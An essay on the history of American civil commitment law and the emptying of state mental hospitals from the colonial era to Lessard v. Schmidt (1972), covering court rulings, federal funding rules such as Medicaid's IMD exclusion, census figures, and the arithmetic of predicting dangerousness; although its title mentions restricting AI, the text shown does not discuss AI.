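# Lessard v. Schmidt, the emptying of American state mental hospitals, and lessons for restricting AI

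## How the state mental hospitals filled, from the colonies to 1955

On October 29, 1971, two police officers picked up Alberta Lessard in front of her home in West Allis, Wisconsin, and took her to a mental health center in Milwaukee. She sued over her detention, and in 1972 a federal court held in *Lessard v. Schmidt* that people facing commitment to a mental hospital must have nearly the same protections as criminal defendants. The country's state mental hospitals had been filling for more than a century, but by the time of the ruling they were already emptying.

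Civil commitment is the court-ordered confinement of a person in a psychiatric hospital without a criminal conviction. American states base it on two powers. The police power, which also underlies criminal law, is the state's authority to restrain people to protect others. *Parens patriae*, Latin for "parent of the country", is the state's authority to act as guardian of people who cannot look after themselves. *Civil Commitment Law with a Focus on Hospitalized Patients* (Masolak, Parker and Lincoln, 2023) traces it to English common law. Which power a state invokes affects what it should have to prove. A state that confines someone to protect others ought to have to show that the person is dangerous. If the aim is care, illness and some prospect of benefit may seem enough, and a trial can seem like an obstacle to treatment.

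### From danger to need for treatment

Circuit Judge Sprecher, who wrote the court's opinion in *Lessard v. Schmidt*, included a short history of commitment to show how far the states had moved from using danger as the test. He chose the history to support a ruling, but its outline is accurate. In the colonies, families cared for their mentally ill relatives. The first mental hospital opened in 1751, and few others followed before the middle of the nineteenth century. A New York law of 1788 let two or more justices issue a warrant to confine the "furiously madd", people too dangerous to be at large, and left other "lunatics" to their friends and relatives.

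That rule was narrow but harsh. The law was an act for punishing "disorderly persons", a class that also included fortune tellers, tramps and prostitutes. According to *Buffalo Medical and Surgical Association*, an old record of a medical society, the justices could keep the insane in chains. Historians disagree about how the insane fared outside confinement. Sprecher followed the journalist and historian Albert Deutsch, who described mentally ill paupers driven from towns and wandering in bands. Grob (1994), in *Government and Mental Health Policy*, found little evidence that communities treated the insane more harshly than other dependent people. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the towns Deutsch described expelled paupers of every kind.

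In 1845 Josiah Oakes, an inmate of a Massachusetts institution, asked the state's highest court to rule his confinement illegal. Chief Justice Shaw based the right to confine on a "great law of humanity" that covered people whose liberty would endanger themselves or others. He also limited how long confinement could last: "The restraint can continue as long as the necessity continues." Sprecher read the decision as introducing danger to oneself as a ground for commitment, and thought it departed greatly from the English practice it grew out of. An English ward regained control of his property in lucid periods and could demand an accounting from the King, whereas an American patient lost his liberty altogether, perhaps permanently.

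Shaw had also told courts to ask whether restraint would help the patient recover. That question goes well beyond whether the patient is dangerous, and doctors soon relied on it. Sprecher quoted Shaw's words but gave them little weight.

The risk that commitment would be abused became a public cause. Illinois law allowed a husband to commit his wife on request. In 1860 Elizabeth Packard's husband, a minister with whom she had quarreled over religion, used this law to commit her, and she spent three years in the state asylum at Jacksonville. After her release, a jury took seven minutes to find her sane. She campaigned for years, and Illinois and several other states passed laws that required a jury trial or public hearing before commitment.

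Doctors responded in 1869, when a committee of the Illinois State Medical Society presented its *Report of Committee on Insanity*. The committee argued that insanity was curable mainly in its early stages, but a county court might not sit for weeks or months, and the patient might spend that time in jail. It also argued that families who dreaded the publicity would lock up a relative at home instead. The committee's chairman had watched the trial of a woman with puerperal mania, a severe disturbance after childbirth. Two men held her in a courtroom for two hours before a gaping crowd, and though she had been fairly quiet before, she ended up raving. The doctors also thought juries added nothing, since plain cases didn't need them and they had to rely on medical witnesses in obscure ones. They wanted relatives to be able to commit a patient on one physician's sworn certificate, with an inquiry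 afterwards if someone complained to a judge and the judge saw fit to order one.

Much of this is persuasive about the harm done by delay and exposure, but the arithmetic is weak. The committee held that the law made ninety-nine patients suffer to spare one a possible injustice, and that nobody had authenticated a single false imprisonment in Illinois. It wrote this only a few years after the Packard verdict. Doctors were also badly placed to know how often their own certificates were wrong, since hardly anyone else would check them under the system they preferred. Alongside Shaw's opinion, the committee cited a legal treatise by Wharton and Stillé, which held that restoring a patient to health could justify confinement even if the patient endangered no one. This principle, which long outlasted the report, is a need-for-treatment standard. It allows commitment because a person is ill and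 would benefit from care.

Over the following eighty years the doctors got most of what they had asked for. Jury procedures proved too slow for emergencies, and Masolak and colleagues recount that before the First World War states began to allow short hospital stays at the request of a physician or the police, with a court hearing if the patient wanted one. In 1951 the National Institute of Mental Health issued a model law, the Draft Act Governing Hospitalization of the Mentally Ill. It favored voluntary admission and gave emergency patients a right to a prompt hearing and a lawyer, but the state laws that drew on it let psychiatrists make many of the decisions again. When the police came for Lessard, Wisconsin's law defined mental illness as disease that required care and treatment for the welfare of the person, of others or of the community. A judge could commit someone if "satisfied" that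 they met this definition.

### Who paid

Money largely determined which of the people who could legally be confined actually were. In the first half of the nineteenth century, according to Grob, a state would usually pay to build a hospital, while the patient's home community paid for his keep. Local poorhouses, called almshouses, cost less. Local officials therefore had a reason to leave mentally ill people in them, to pay the hospital late, and to press for discharges whatever the doctors thought. By 1860 Wisconsin and four other states had taken over the full cost of hospital care, but they never had enough beds, and counties kept housing many people themselves. Wisconsin later subsidized county asylums for chronic patients so that its state hospitals could concentrate on treatment.

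The federal government left the care of the mentally ill to the states. Dorothea Dix, the best-known campaigner for asylums, lobbied Congress for six years to support the indigent insane with grants of federal land, and in 1854 Congress voted ten million acres. President Franklin Pierce vetoed the bill on the ground that federal aid would dry up local charity and leave the states begging for more. According to *Opening the Door Wider to Community Support*, the states bore virtually the whole cost of long-term care until 1965.

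Reformers blamed poor care on the division of responsibility between counties and the state. New York ended this division with the State Care Act of 1890, which made insane people wards of the state. County authorities fought the change, and the bill failed in 1888 and 1889 before it passed, according to *New York State Care System Complete* (1896). Other states followed, and after 1900 state care was the general rule.

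The reformers had wanted better treatment, but they had also created a place where counties could send people at no cost to themselves. Local officials began to redefine senility as a psychiatric condition, moved old people from the almshouses into the state hospitals, and shut the almshouses down. Grob judged that they did this far more to save money than out of kindness.

### Who was inside, and for how long

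The psychiatrist Jeffrey Geller, in *The Rise and Demise of America's Psychiatric Hospitals* (Psychiatry Online, 2019), attributes most of the growth between 1900 and 1955 to two groups, people with syphilis and the elderly. He differs from Grob in explaining the growth in elderly patients, arguing that industrial life broke up the large households that had kept grandparents at home. According to the Council of State Governments' *State Action in Mental Health, 1955* (1955), the number of Americans aged 65 and over had tripled in fifty years, while the number of them in state hospitals had multiplied by nine. An old person had therefore become about three times as likely to live in a state hospital. That increase is equally consistent with the emptied almshouses and the smaller households, so it doesn't show which counted for more.

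The hospitals did discharge people. Worcester State Hospital in Massachusetts began the fiscal year 1925 with 2,523 patients, took in 643, lost 427 and ended with 2,739. Geller points out that at that pace a hospital could gain 2,000 patients in a decade. Many old people went to state hospitals at the end of their lives. Of the 427 patients Worcester lost, 183 had died. Nearly half of those who died were 65 or older, and 29 percent of the deaths came within three months of admission.

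Other patients lived in the hospitals for years. Kramer (1953), in *Long-Range Studies of Mental Hospital Patients*, reported that half the residents of state hospitals had been there for more than eight years and a quarter for more than sixteen. Yet Grob cites a study of more than 15,000 admissions to a Pennsylvania hospital between 1916 and 1950, in which 61 to 72 percent of patients left within a year. Both findings can be true because long-stay patients accumulate. If a hospital admits 100 people a year, and 90 of them stay six months while 10 stay twenty years, the short-stay patients will fill 45 beds and the long-stay patients will eventually fill 200.

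The residents on any given day thus differed considerably from the people being admitted. In the seven states for which Kramer had details, patients with schizophrenia made up 47 percent of residents, with a median stay of 10.5 years, but only about a fifth of first admissions. Patients with mental diseases of old age made up 27 percent of first admissions but only 11 percent of residents, because so many of them died soon after arriving. Around 30 percent of residents were 65 or older, but many of them had entered young and grown old in the hospital rather than being admitted with a disease of old age.

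Medical progress both reduced and increased the number of patients in hospitals. Kramer compared patients admitted in New York in 1914 with patients admitted in seven states in 1948, a comparison he called hazardous. The share of schizophrenic patients out of the hospital within a year rose from 33 to 56 percent. Among patients with diseases of old age, the share who died within a year fell from 56 to 42 percent. Patients who once would have died now needed beds, and the share still in the hospital at the end of the year rose from 27 to 42 percent.

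### Overcrowding and the peak

Conditions were poor before the Second World War and worsened during it, when military service and war work drew away staff, from doctors to farm hands. In 1945, according to the National Mental Health Committee, hospitals spent an average of $1.06 a day on each patient and had one full-time employee for every 6.8 patients. Those employees were divided between day and night shifts, so far fewer were on duty at any one time.

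The public learned of this just after the war. In 1946, Mary Jane Ward published *The Snake Pit*, a novel drawn from her stay at Rockland State Hospital in New York, and *Life* magazine ran an article by Albert Maisel with photographs from the Byberry hospital in Pennsylvania and Cleveland State Hospital in Ohio. A film of Ward's novel came out in 1948, and Deutsch, whose history Sprecher would later use, published *The Shame of the States* the same year.

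The states responded by spending more. By 1956 daily spending per patient had reached $3.26, which the committee thought a considerable rise even after inflation, though the Veterans Administration was spending $8.99. The hospitals were still short of space, according to numbers used by Morton Birnbaum, a doctor and lawyer who argued that patients had a right to treatment. *My Father's Advocacy for a Right to Treatment* (2010), by his daughter, repeats his numbers for 1958: public institutions had 545,000 patients and room for 520,000, and the states that ran them judged 85,000 of those places fire or health hazards. By those numbers, about one patient in five had no acceptable bed.

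The state hospital census, the number of patients in state and county mental hospitals on a given day, peaked in 1955. *Deinstitutionalization* (Mechanic and Rochefort, 1990) puts the peak at 559,000, and *Psychosis Without Meaning* puts it at 557,969. A federal summary, *Mental Patient Data for Fiscal Year 1956*, gives only 539,281 for 1955, probably because its returns did not cover every hospital system. New York held 93,314 patients that year (Eide, 2018, *Systems Under Strain*), about a sixth of the national total. Half of all hospital beds in the United States were psychiatric.

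Larger totals are common and usually count more kinds of institution. In 1950 Kramer found 577,246 residents in all long-stay psychiatric hospitals, including 489,930 in state hospitals, 21,687 in county and city hospitals, 51,553 in veterans' hospitals and 14,076 in private ones. Another 94,000 patients lived outside the hospitals but remained under their supervision. Some writers also include people in separate institutions for those then called "mentally deficient", which housed about 134,000 by 1955.

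The same caution applies to Sprecher's 1972 comparison with prisons. He cited 679,000 people confined in mental institutions in 1963 and 250,000 in all state and federal prisons. State and county hospitals never held 679,000 people, so his total must include other institutions, and his prison figure leaves out local jails. Hospital residents still outnumber prisoners by more than two to one if the 559,000 residents of 1955 are compared with the 1963 prison count.

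State governments expected the number to keep rising, by about 10,000 a year according to the Council of State Governments. In 1955 Florida was finishing a 1,000-bed hospital near Miami, and Oregon had just approved the first $6 million for a 1,500-bed hospital in the Portland area.

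## Drugs, federal money and the first discharges, 1954 to 1974

The number of patients in state mental hospitals fell in 1956, although the states had been building for an increase. Time's *Hopeful Reverse* reported about 7,000 fewer patients than in 1955, despite a record 186,000 admissions. Time called this the first reversal of a rise that had seemed inevitable, though the federal count in *Mental Patient Data for Fiscal Year 1956* shows an earlier, short-lived drop of 0.3 percent. From 1956 the state hospital census fell every year for three decades.

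### The census from 1955 to 1972

Steckel's *Patients in mental hospitals, by type of hospital* gives a figure for every year up to 1970. The figures below for 1971 and 1972 are estimates. They assume that the census fell by a steady 10.5 percent a year from 337,619 in 1970 to 193,436 in 1975, the counts that Mechanic and Rochefort report. The same assumption gives 216,000 for 1974, which is close to the count by the General Accounting Office, the agency that audits federal programs for Congress. GAO (1977) found a fall of 57 percent from 504,600 in 1963, which leaves about 217,000.

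| Year | Patients in state and county hospitals (thousands) | Change on the year before (thousands) | Total fall since 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 559 | | |
| 1956 | 551 | −8 | 1% |
| 1957 | 549 | −2 | 2% |
| 1958 | 545 | −4 | 3% |
| 1959 | 542 | −3 | 3% |
| 1960 | 536 | −6 | 4% |
| 1961 | 527 | −9 | 6% |
| 1962 | 516 | −11 | 8% |
| 1963 | 505 | −11 | 10% |
| 1964 | 490 | −15 | 12% |
| 1965 | 475 | −15 | 15% |
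| 1966 | 452 | −23 | 19% |
| 1967 | 426 | −26 | 24% |
| 1968 | 399 | −27 | 29% |
| 1969 | 370 | −29 | 34% |
| 1970 | 338 | −32 | 40% |
| 1971 (estimate) | 302 | −36 | 46% |
| 1972 (estimate) | 270 | −32 | 52% |

When the court ruled in Lessard's case, the hospitals had already lost about half their patients, most of them after 1965. Mechanic and Rochefort cite the sociologist William Gronfein's calculation that the number of patients fell by an average of 1.75 percent a year in the decade before 1965 and 8.6 percent a year in the decade after. The decline sped up gradually, from about 1 percent a year in 1960 to 3 percent in 1964, before Medicaid existed, and to nearly 9 percent in 1970.

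Admissions to the hospitals more than doubled, from 178,000 in 1955 to 385,000 in 1970, and peaked the following year. But patients stayed for much less time. Dividing the census by the year's admissions, which is only a rough guide when numbers are changing, gives an average stay of about three years in 1955 and less than eleven months in 1970. Any explanation of the emptying has to account for why hospitals became able or willing to discharge patients so much sooner.

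### What the drugs changed

Chlorpromazine, from France, entered American psychiatric practice in 1954, at about the same time as reserpine, from India. Rochefort's *Origins of the “Third Psychiatric Revolution”* recounts that American doctors and hospital administrators distrusted both drugs and ran their own tests before accepting them. The drugs reduced anxiety and other symptoms while leaving the patient awake. Staff needed to tie down or seclude fewer people, and on calmer wards they could run activities that prepared patients to leave. Relatives who had been afraid to take someone home had some reason to expect more predictable behavior. Early discharge programs soon became common.

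The drugs made discharge possible for many patients, but they do not seem to have been enough to empty the hospitals. The census fell by only 4 percent in the five years after 1955. If the drugs had been enough, the fall should have been steepest in those first years, when the wards held the largest backlog of patients who had never taken them. Some hospitals had begun to relax their rules and release more patients before the drugs arrived, and Kramer's comparison of 1914 with 1948 had already shown release rates rising. Mechanic and Rochefort point to problems that drugs could not solve. Hospitals that were more willing to discharge patients often had nowhere to send them, and the patients had nothing to live on.

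The drugs also changed opinion. Rochefort argues that they made mental illness look more like other illnesses and gave hope to people who treated chronic patients. Politicians could now propose to replace the asylum without seeming to abandon its inmates.

### A plan to replace the hospitals

The idea of treating people outside hospitals was older than the drugs. Military psychiatrists in the Second World War had found that soldiers treated early and intensively recovered at high rates, even those with psychosis. Robert Felix, a psychiatrist in the federal Public Health Service, wanted to treat civilians the same way. He wrote the National Mental Health Act of 1946, which funded research, training and trial clinics and created the National Institute of Mental Health. According to Grob, some people at the hearings worried that federal money might support patients in state institutions, and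 Felix told Congress that the law ruled this out.

In 1955 Congress backed a Joint Commission on Mental Illness and Health, which the American Psychiatric Association had proposed. The commission spent nearly six years and $3 million on its report, *Action for Mental Health*, published in 1961. The commission recommended that states stop building hospitals of more than 1,000 beds, stop admitting patients to existing ones that large, and turn state hospitals into centers for long-term care of chronic diseases, including mental illness. It also recommended one full-time clinic for every 50,000 people. It proposed that spending double in five years and triple in ten, with the federal government providing much of the money.

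State-employed psychiatrists attacked the report. Newton Bigelow, a senior New York hospital official, argued that the hospitals looked after chronically ill people and that a shortage of staff caused bad treatment. Felix's institute, by contrast, thought the commission was too attached to hospitals. The institute wanted the existing kind of mental hospital to disappear within twenty-five years. A task force that advised President Kennedy, with Felix as its guiding member, took the institute's view.

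Kennedy put the plan to Congress in February 1963 and said it could cut the number of patients in mental institutions by half or more within a decade or two. The political scientist Isabel Perera writes in *Deinstitutionalization in the United States* that the plan called for 2,000 community mental health centers. Grob reports targets of 500 centers by 1970 and 1,500 by 1990, which also total 2,000 if the 1,500 were in addition to the first 500. Mechanic and Rochefort write that 1,500 centers were needed to cover the country.

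The plan depended on patients having somewhere to live. Its supporters assumed that most would go home to relatives who could look after them, but figures from Felix's own institute made this doubtful. In 1960, 48 percent of mental hospital patients had never married, 12 percent were widowed and 13 percent were divorced or separated. Nearly three quarters therefore had no husband or wife to return to, though some had parents or siblings who would take them in. Grob found that the planners rarely considered such facts.

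### The centers and their missing staff

The Community Mental Health Centers Act, which Kennedy signed shortly before his death, was much smaller than the plan. It authorized at most $150 million over three years, about $1.5 billion in 2023 prices (Perera's "$1.5 million" is a misprint). Spread over 2,000 centers, the $150 million would have been $75,000 each. States had to pay between a third and two thirds of the construction costs, and the act provided no money for staff.

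Kennedy's task force had recommended a federal subsidy for staff that would shrink over time. The American Medical Association, most of whose members were in private practice, campaigned against the subsidy, expecting it to create a public mental health workforce. Its Council on Legislative Activities strongly opposed paying for staff, though its Council on Mental Health was fairly sympathetic. In June 1963 the association's elected assembly, the House of Delegates, voted to disapprove the bill. Conservatives in the House of Representatives then deleted the staffing provisions.

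The act helped to build about 200 centers. Congress later added money, and the number of centers that had received federal funding reached about 400 by the early 1970s, 603 by November 1975 and a little over 700 by 1980. By the estimates above, the hospital census had fallen to half its 1963 level by 1973, the first year of the range Kennedy had given for that target. Most of the centers that were supposed to receive the patients did not exist by then.

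Perera attributes the shortage to what she calls negative feedback. When a public service employs many people, its workers and managers have jobs and budgets to defend. They lobby for money, which pays for more staff, who can then lobby harder. Without a strong alliance between workers and managers at the beginning, the process runs in reverse. In the early 1960s, public employees in most states had few rights to organize. The managers of state hospitals belonged to the American Psychiatric Association, but by the 1950s more than 80 percent of its members worked outside mental institutions, and the association wanted to stay on good terms with the American Medical Association. When Congress held a hearing a month after the delegates' vote, the psychiatrists' spokesman supported the bill without pressing for the staff money.

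Congress authorized grants for staff in 1965, but they were temporary and shrank as a center grew older. An internal Bureau of the Budget memorandum had already raised the question of who would "finance operating costs" once the grants ended. In the 1970s Presidents Nixon and Ford vetoed renewals, and Congress overrode the vetoes. Nixon's health secretary withheld the money until a federal judge ordered its release. With federal money shrinking and uncertain, the centers looked for patients who could pay, and few people just out of a state hospital could. People with schizophrenia came to make up only about 15 percent of the centers' patients.

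Grob explains the centers' choice of patients differently. The regulations that Felix's institute wrote for the program in 1964 did not mention state hospitals. The federal government gave its grants directly to local centers, so the state officials who ran the hospitals had little say in whom the centers treated. Local people wanted help with marriages, children and drinking, which were far more common problems than schizophrenia, and the centers responded to that demand. Grob also blames the Vietnam War, which put pressure on every domestic program from about 1967.

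If Perera is right, secure funding and an organized workforce would have kept the centers serving severely ill people. If Grob is right, better-funded centers with the same rules might just have offered more marriage counseling. Perera is more convincing on why the country built so few centers, and Grob on whom they treated. A study that the psychiatric association helped publish in 1969 found that five of eight centers had done little to reduce hospital admissions in their areas. That result fits either explanation, but it suggests that the centers caused little of the fall in the number of hospital patients.

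### Medicaid and the arithmetic of moving a patient

Congress created Medicaid in 1965 to pay for the health care of poor people, and the federal government and the states share the cost. GAO judged that it had affected deinstitutionalization more than any other federal program. This was partly because the law excluded patients under 65 in "institutions for mental diseases", a rule now called the IMD exclusion. In 1972 Congress let states claim Medicaid money for patients under 21 in psychiatric facilities, but working-age adults remained excluded. In its later form, as *Medicaid's IMD Exclusion* (Eide and Gorman, 2021) describes it, the rule generally bars Medicaid from paying for adults aged 21 to 64 in psychiatric institutions with more than 16 beds. General hospitals could still claim Medicaid money for psychiatric patients of any age.

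Congress adopted the exclusion mainly because of cost. It had already left patients in mental institutions out of an expansion of Social Security in 1950. In 1965 Senator Russell Long warned that entering this field was "going to cost a lot of money." Eide and Gorman, who want the exclusion repealed, cite an estimate that Medicaid's initial annual cost would have been nearly 80 percent higher without it. Congress also wanted to encourage care outside institutions, and assumed that the states would keep paying for any hospital care that was still needed.

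To see how the rule affected a state's budget, suppose that a 40-year-old patient in a state hospital can move to an intermediate care facility, a kind of nursing home for people who need more than room and board but less than skilled nursing. Medicaid began to cover these facilities in 1971. GAO put the average cost of a public mental hospital at $11,250 per patient a year in fiscal 1971. In one state in 1975, an intermediate care facility cost about $374 a month, of which the federal government could pay $254 and the state $120. The example assumes that the patient qualifies for Medicaid, that the state alone pays for its hospital, and that most residents of the new facility are not mentally ill, because otherwise the exclusion might apply there too. It doesn't adjust for the rise in prices between 1971 and 1975, so it probably understates the saving.

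| Where the patient lives | Total yearly cost | Federal government pays | State pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| State hospital, under the exclusion | $11,250 | $0 | $11,250 |
| Intermediate care facility | $4,488 | $3,048 | $1,440 |
| State hospital, if Medicaid shared the cost at the same rate | $11,250 | $7,650 | $3,600 |

The state saves $9,810 a year by moving the patient, or 87 percent of what it was paying. About $6,760 of this comes from the facility's lower price and about $3,050 from the federal contribution. If Medicaid had also covered the hospital, the move would have saved the state only $2,160 (last row of the table), so the exclusion made the saving more than four times as large.

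This state's federal rate was 68 percent, against an average of about 55 percent. At the average rate, the state would have paid about $2,020 for the facility and still saved more than $9,200. A more serious weakness in the comparison is that $11,250 is an average. When one patient leaves, the hospital still has to heat the ward and pay the night nurse, so the state saves the full amount only when enough patients leave for the hospital to close wards and cut staff. That gave states a reason to move people in large numbers. The facility was also cheaper partly because it provided less. GAO found many nursing homes that had no staff or plans for residents with psychiatric needs.

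The hospitals had received almost no federal money for such patients before 1965, so the exclusion took nothing away from them. It mattered because the federal government had begun to share the cost of the alternatives. States responded to this incentive to different degrees. In the five states GAO examined, the number of hospital patients fell between 1963 and 1974 by 38 percent in Maryland, by between 66 and 70 percent in Massachusetts, Oregon and Michigan, and by 84 percent in Nebraska. Federal rates varied a little between these states, but hardly enough to explain such a range, and state officials still had to decide how far to reduce the number of patients.

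### Why elderly patients moved too

The exclusion did not apply to people aged 65 and over. States could choose to cover their care in mental hospitals through Medicaid, and by August 1975, 42 jurisdictions did. Medicare, the federal health insurance for the elderly that Congress created alongside Medicaid, also paid for some psychiatric hospital care. Yet the number of elderly patients in public mental hospitals fell from 153,000 in 1962 to 78,000 in 1972.

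The last row of the table helps explain why. With federal help at 68 percent, an elderly patient in a state hospital would still have cost the state $3,600 a year, compared with $1,440 in an intermediate care facility. Moving the patient saved less than moving a 40-year-old, but it still cut the state's bill by 60 percent. Medicare also paid for no more than 190 days in a psychiatric hospital over a person's lifetime. To claim under either program, a hospital had to meet federal standards of staffing and safety, and several large state hospitals lost their place in Medicare for failing to do so.

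Elderly patients also had more places to go, because the number of nursing home beds more than tripled between 1960 and 1970. Perera points to a little-noticed 1966 provision that let private homes, but not public ones, earn a modest profit on Medicare patients. The allowed profit took into account what owners spent on buildings, which encouraged them to build. Once the beds existed, a state could move an elderly patient without arranging housing, meals and nursing separately.

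Grob thinks the states were repeating what counties had done when they emptied their almshouses into the state hospitals. The states now moved old people to nursing homes, and the federal government paid much of the bill. The number of elderly nursing home residents with mental disorders rose from 188,000 in 1963 to 368,000 in 1969. This increase of 180,000 is more than twice the fall in elderly hospital patients over the whole decade. Many of these residents had therefore probably never lived in a state hospital for long, and some had gone straight to a nursing home when they would once have gone to a hospital. This fits the fall in admissions of people over 65 to state and county mental hospitals, from 146 per 100,000 in 1965 to 69 in 1972.

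However, the number of elderly patients fell only slightly faster than the whole census. It fell by 49 percent between 1962 and 1972, while the census fell by about 48 percent, by the estimate above. Because the elderly made up only roughly 30 percent of patients at both dates, the move to nursing homes, though important for old people, does not explain most of the fall in the census.

### An income outside the hospital

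Younger patients who were well enough to live in boarding houses needed money for rent, and federal help with this began before Medicaid. In 1962 the Department of Health, Education and Welfare allowed welfare payments to patients whom hospitals had released conditionally, and disabled people could get aid from joint federal and state programs. In January 1974 Supplemental Security Income, enacted in 1972, replaced these programs with a single federal payment to poor people who were elderly, blind or disabled. It paid up to $146 a month in fiscal 1975.

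The saving for a state was even simpler than with Medicaid, because a patient who left the hospital and lived on this income cost the state nothing for board and lodging unless it chose to add a supplement, as many did. Recipients also generally qualified for Medicaid, which could pay for their drugs. The program paid nothing to people in public institutions, except up to $25 a month for those whose care Medicaid covered. Until October 1976 the same rule applied to publicly run group homes. Former patients could therefore lose their income by moving into a small home opened by a county, while a private owner could fill a run-down house with them and collect that income as rent.

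Perera reports that the institutionalized population fell by a record 13.3 percent in the year after Congress enacted the program. But the census was already falling by nearly 9 percent a year in 1970, before the law passed. The new income probably hastened a decline that would have continued without it.

### Who might have defended the hospitals

Perera also applies her feedback argument to the hospitals. In 1965 and again in 1972, Congress left public mental hospitals out of programs that might have supported them, and met almost no resistance. The largest union of public employees was focused on its members' pensions and health insurance, and the psychiatric association was focused on coverage for private practice. As patients left, the hospitals lost revenue and staff, and the staff were the people most likely to object the next time.

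The union did object by the mid-1970s, when about a quarter of its million members worked in mental health. It published "Out of Their Beds and into the Streets", an attack on deinstitutionalization, and later asked Congress to end the Medicaid exclusion for adults between 21 and 65. The union had an obvious interest in hospital jobs, but it had also identified the rule that made those jobs so expensive for the states. The psychiatric association asked only for unspecified changes to Medicaid. The Mental Health Systems Act of 1980 left the exclusion in place and renewed grants for the centers without securing them for the long term.

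It is harder to show that a united front would have won. Perera compares the United States with France, where psychiatrists and public employees did act together, but American reformers faced a Congress determined not to take over a cost that the states had paid for more than a century. Congress ended even the 1980 grants within a year of President Reagan's election, when it repealed the act and replaced its programs with block grants to the states at sharply lower funding.

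## The legal case against commitment, 1960 to 1972

While federal money was drawing patients out of the state hospitals, a few lawyers and doctors were arguing that the states had no right to hold many of them. In a 1974 lecture, *Emerging Legal Rights for the Mentally Handicapped*, Bruce Ennis guessed that as late as 1972 only ten to fifteen lawyers in the country knew enough to bring a sophisticated commitment case. Ennis was one of them, having joined the New York Civil Liberties Union in 1968 to run its project on mental illness. Some critics wanted better hospitals and others wanted to end involuntary commitment altogether, but their arguments reached the courts at about the same time.

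### Treatment or release

Morton Birnbaum, the doctor and lawyer who had publicized the shortage of usable beds, wanted better hospitals. Fifty publications rejected his article on the subject over two years before the American Bar Association's journal printed it in 1960. He argued that when someone has committed no crime and a state confines him because he needs treatment, the state must treat him. Otherwise the state has no ground for confining him, and his confinement amounts to a prison term with no conviction and no end date. Because the Constitution forbids states to take away liberty without due process of law, he concluded that a court should order the hospital to treat the patient properly or release him, however ill he is.

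Birnbaum meant the last step as a threat. According to *Civil Commitment*, a 1974 law review note, he hoped that releases would alarm the public into paying for proper hospitals. The journal's editors supported him. Birnbaum (1972) recalled in *The Right to Treatment* that they had called the state of the hospitals "a wrong which demands correction."

Judges were much less receptive. Edward Stephens, who had a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia, spent more than thirty years in Creedmoor State Hospital in New York. In one of those years, nobody wrote in his chart. He worked in the kitchen seven days a week without pay, and the hospital had fewer doctors per patient than Sing Sing prison. *My Father's Advocacy for a Right to Treatment* recounts that one judge told Birnbaum he must think the judge was crazy if he wanted a crazy man released merely for lack of care. Birnbaum took Stephens's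 claim to state and federal courts twelve times, and none would hear it.

The judge had a point, because releasing a patient does not treat him. Ennis later strengthened the argument. He held that the Constitution contains no right to treatment but does protect liberty, which a state may take away only if it gives something substantial in return. On this view, a state that gives a harmless patient only custody must release him. The argument is weaker for a dangerous patient who gets no treatment, because the state can still claim to be protecting other people.

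### What a diagnosis could prove

Other critics doubted that psychiatrists knew whom to confine. The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz argued in *The Myth of Mental Illness* (1961) that a disease is something wrong with the body, whereas most of what his colleagues called mental illness was conduct that troubled the patient or other people. If so, commitment punishes people for conduct that no legislature has made a crime. Szasz wanted the state to prosecute people who broke the law and leave the rest alone. The sociologist Erving Goffman, who had spent a year observing St. Elizabeths Hospital in Washington, argued in *Asylums* (1961) that life in a mental hospital shapes how patients behave. A patient who withdraws or protests may be responding sensibly to a locked ward. If the staff record that behavior as a symptom, their observations are poor evidence that the patient needs to be there.

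Szasz's argument depends heavily on the word "disease". Syphilis and senile brain damage, which had filled many hospital beds, are diseases even by his definition, but that does not settle whether the state may confine the people who have them. Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl (1968), in *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment*, criticized him for this. They thought a court needed to know whether the person could think rationally about his condition, how he would fare with and without treatment, and how likely he was to do something dangerous. They did not think it mattered whether germs, genes or experience had caused the condition.

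Ennis made a narrower attack that a judge could use without settling what mental illness is. Studies suggested that psychiatrists agreed on a broad category, such as psychosis or neurosis, only about 60 percent of the time, and on a specific diagnosis about 40 percent of the time. Ennis said that lie detectors were right 90 to 95 percent of the time, yet appeals courts still would not admit their results over an objection. The comparison is loose because the figures for psychiatrists measure agreement, while his figure for lie detectors measures accuracy and was generous. But disagreement is still evidence of error, because when two doctors give the same patient incompatible diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong.

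In *Prisoners of Psychiatry*, Ennis (1972) proposed tighter criteria, time limits and outpatient clinics as steps toward abolishing involuntary commitment. According to a review in Kirkus Reviews, he expected the system to break down if every patient simply got a lawyer and a hearing. Figures from Bellevue Hospital in New York support him. In 1969 it took in about 12,000 involuntary patients, all of whom had a right to a hearing, and 531 of them got one. Ennis doubted that the state had enough judges to hear the rest.

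This was a new position for civil libertarians. *The ACLU's 'Mental Illness' Cop-Out*, a Reason essay that accuses the American Civil Liberties Union of betraying its principles, points out that the organization had begun drafting its own model commitment laws toward the end of the Second World War.

### The arithmetic of prediction

Livermore, a law professor, and his co-authors, a psychiatrist and a psychologist, asked what could justify confining people who had committed no crime. The state can punish convicts because they chose to break a rule they knew about, but it needs another reason to single out people with mental illness who are not guilty of anything. Danger alone did not explain the difference in treatment, because researchers could already identify groups, from their backgrounds, in which 50 to 80 percent would soon commit crimes, and nobody proposed to lock those groups up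 in advance. Livermore and his co-authors also knew of no data showing that people with paranoia were more likely than anyone else to commit a crime.

They then showed that even an excellent test for danger would confine mostly harmless people. Suppose that one person in a thousand will kill, and that a test classifies 95 percent of killers and 95 percent of everyone else correctly. If the state tests 100,000 people, the test will identify 95 of the 100 who will kill, but it will also wrongly identify 4,995 of the 99,900 who will not. A state that acted on the results would confine 5,090 people, fewer than 2 percent of whom would have killed. That is about 53 harmless people for each killer (the article's "fifty-four" is a small slip). The errors far outnumber the correct identifications because there are 999 harmless people for every killer in the population.

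The calculation assumed a more accurate test than any that existed. It also made the problem harder than it usually is by assuming that the state tests everybody and acts on a single result. In practice, a relative or a police officer has usually singled someone out already. The calculation's result depends heavily on how common killing is in the group tested. The table applies the same test to 100,000 people in groups with different levels of risk.

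| Share of the group who will kill | Killers confined | Harmless people confined | Harmless people per killer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 53 |
| 0.5% | 475 | 4,975 | 10 |
| 5% | 4,750 | 4,750 | 1 |
| 20% | 19,000 | 4,000 | 0.2 |

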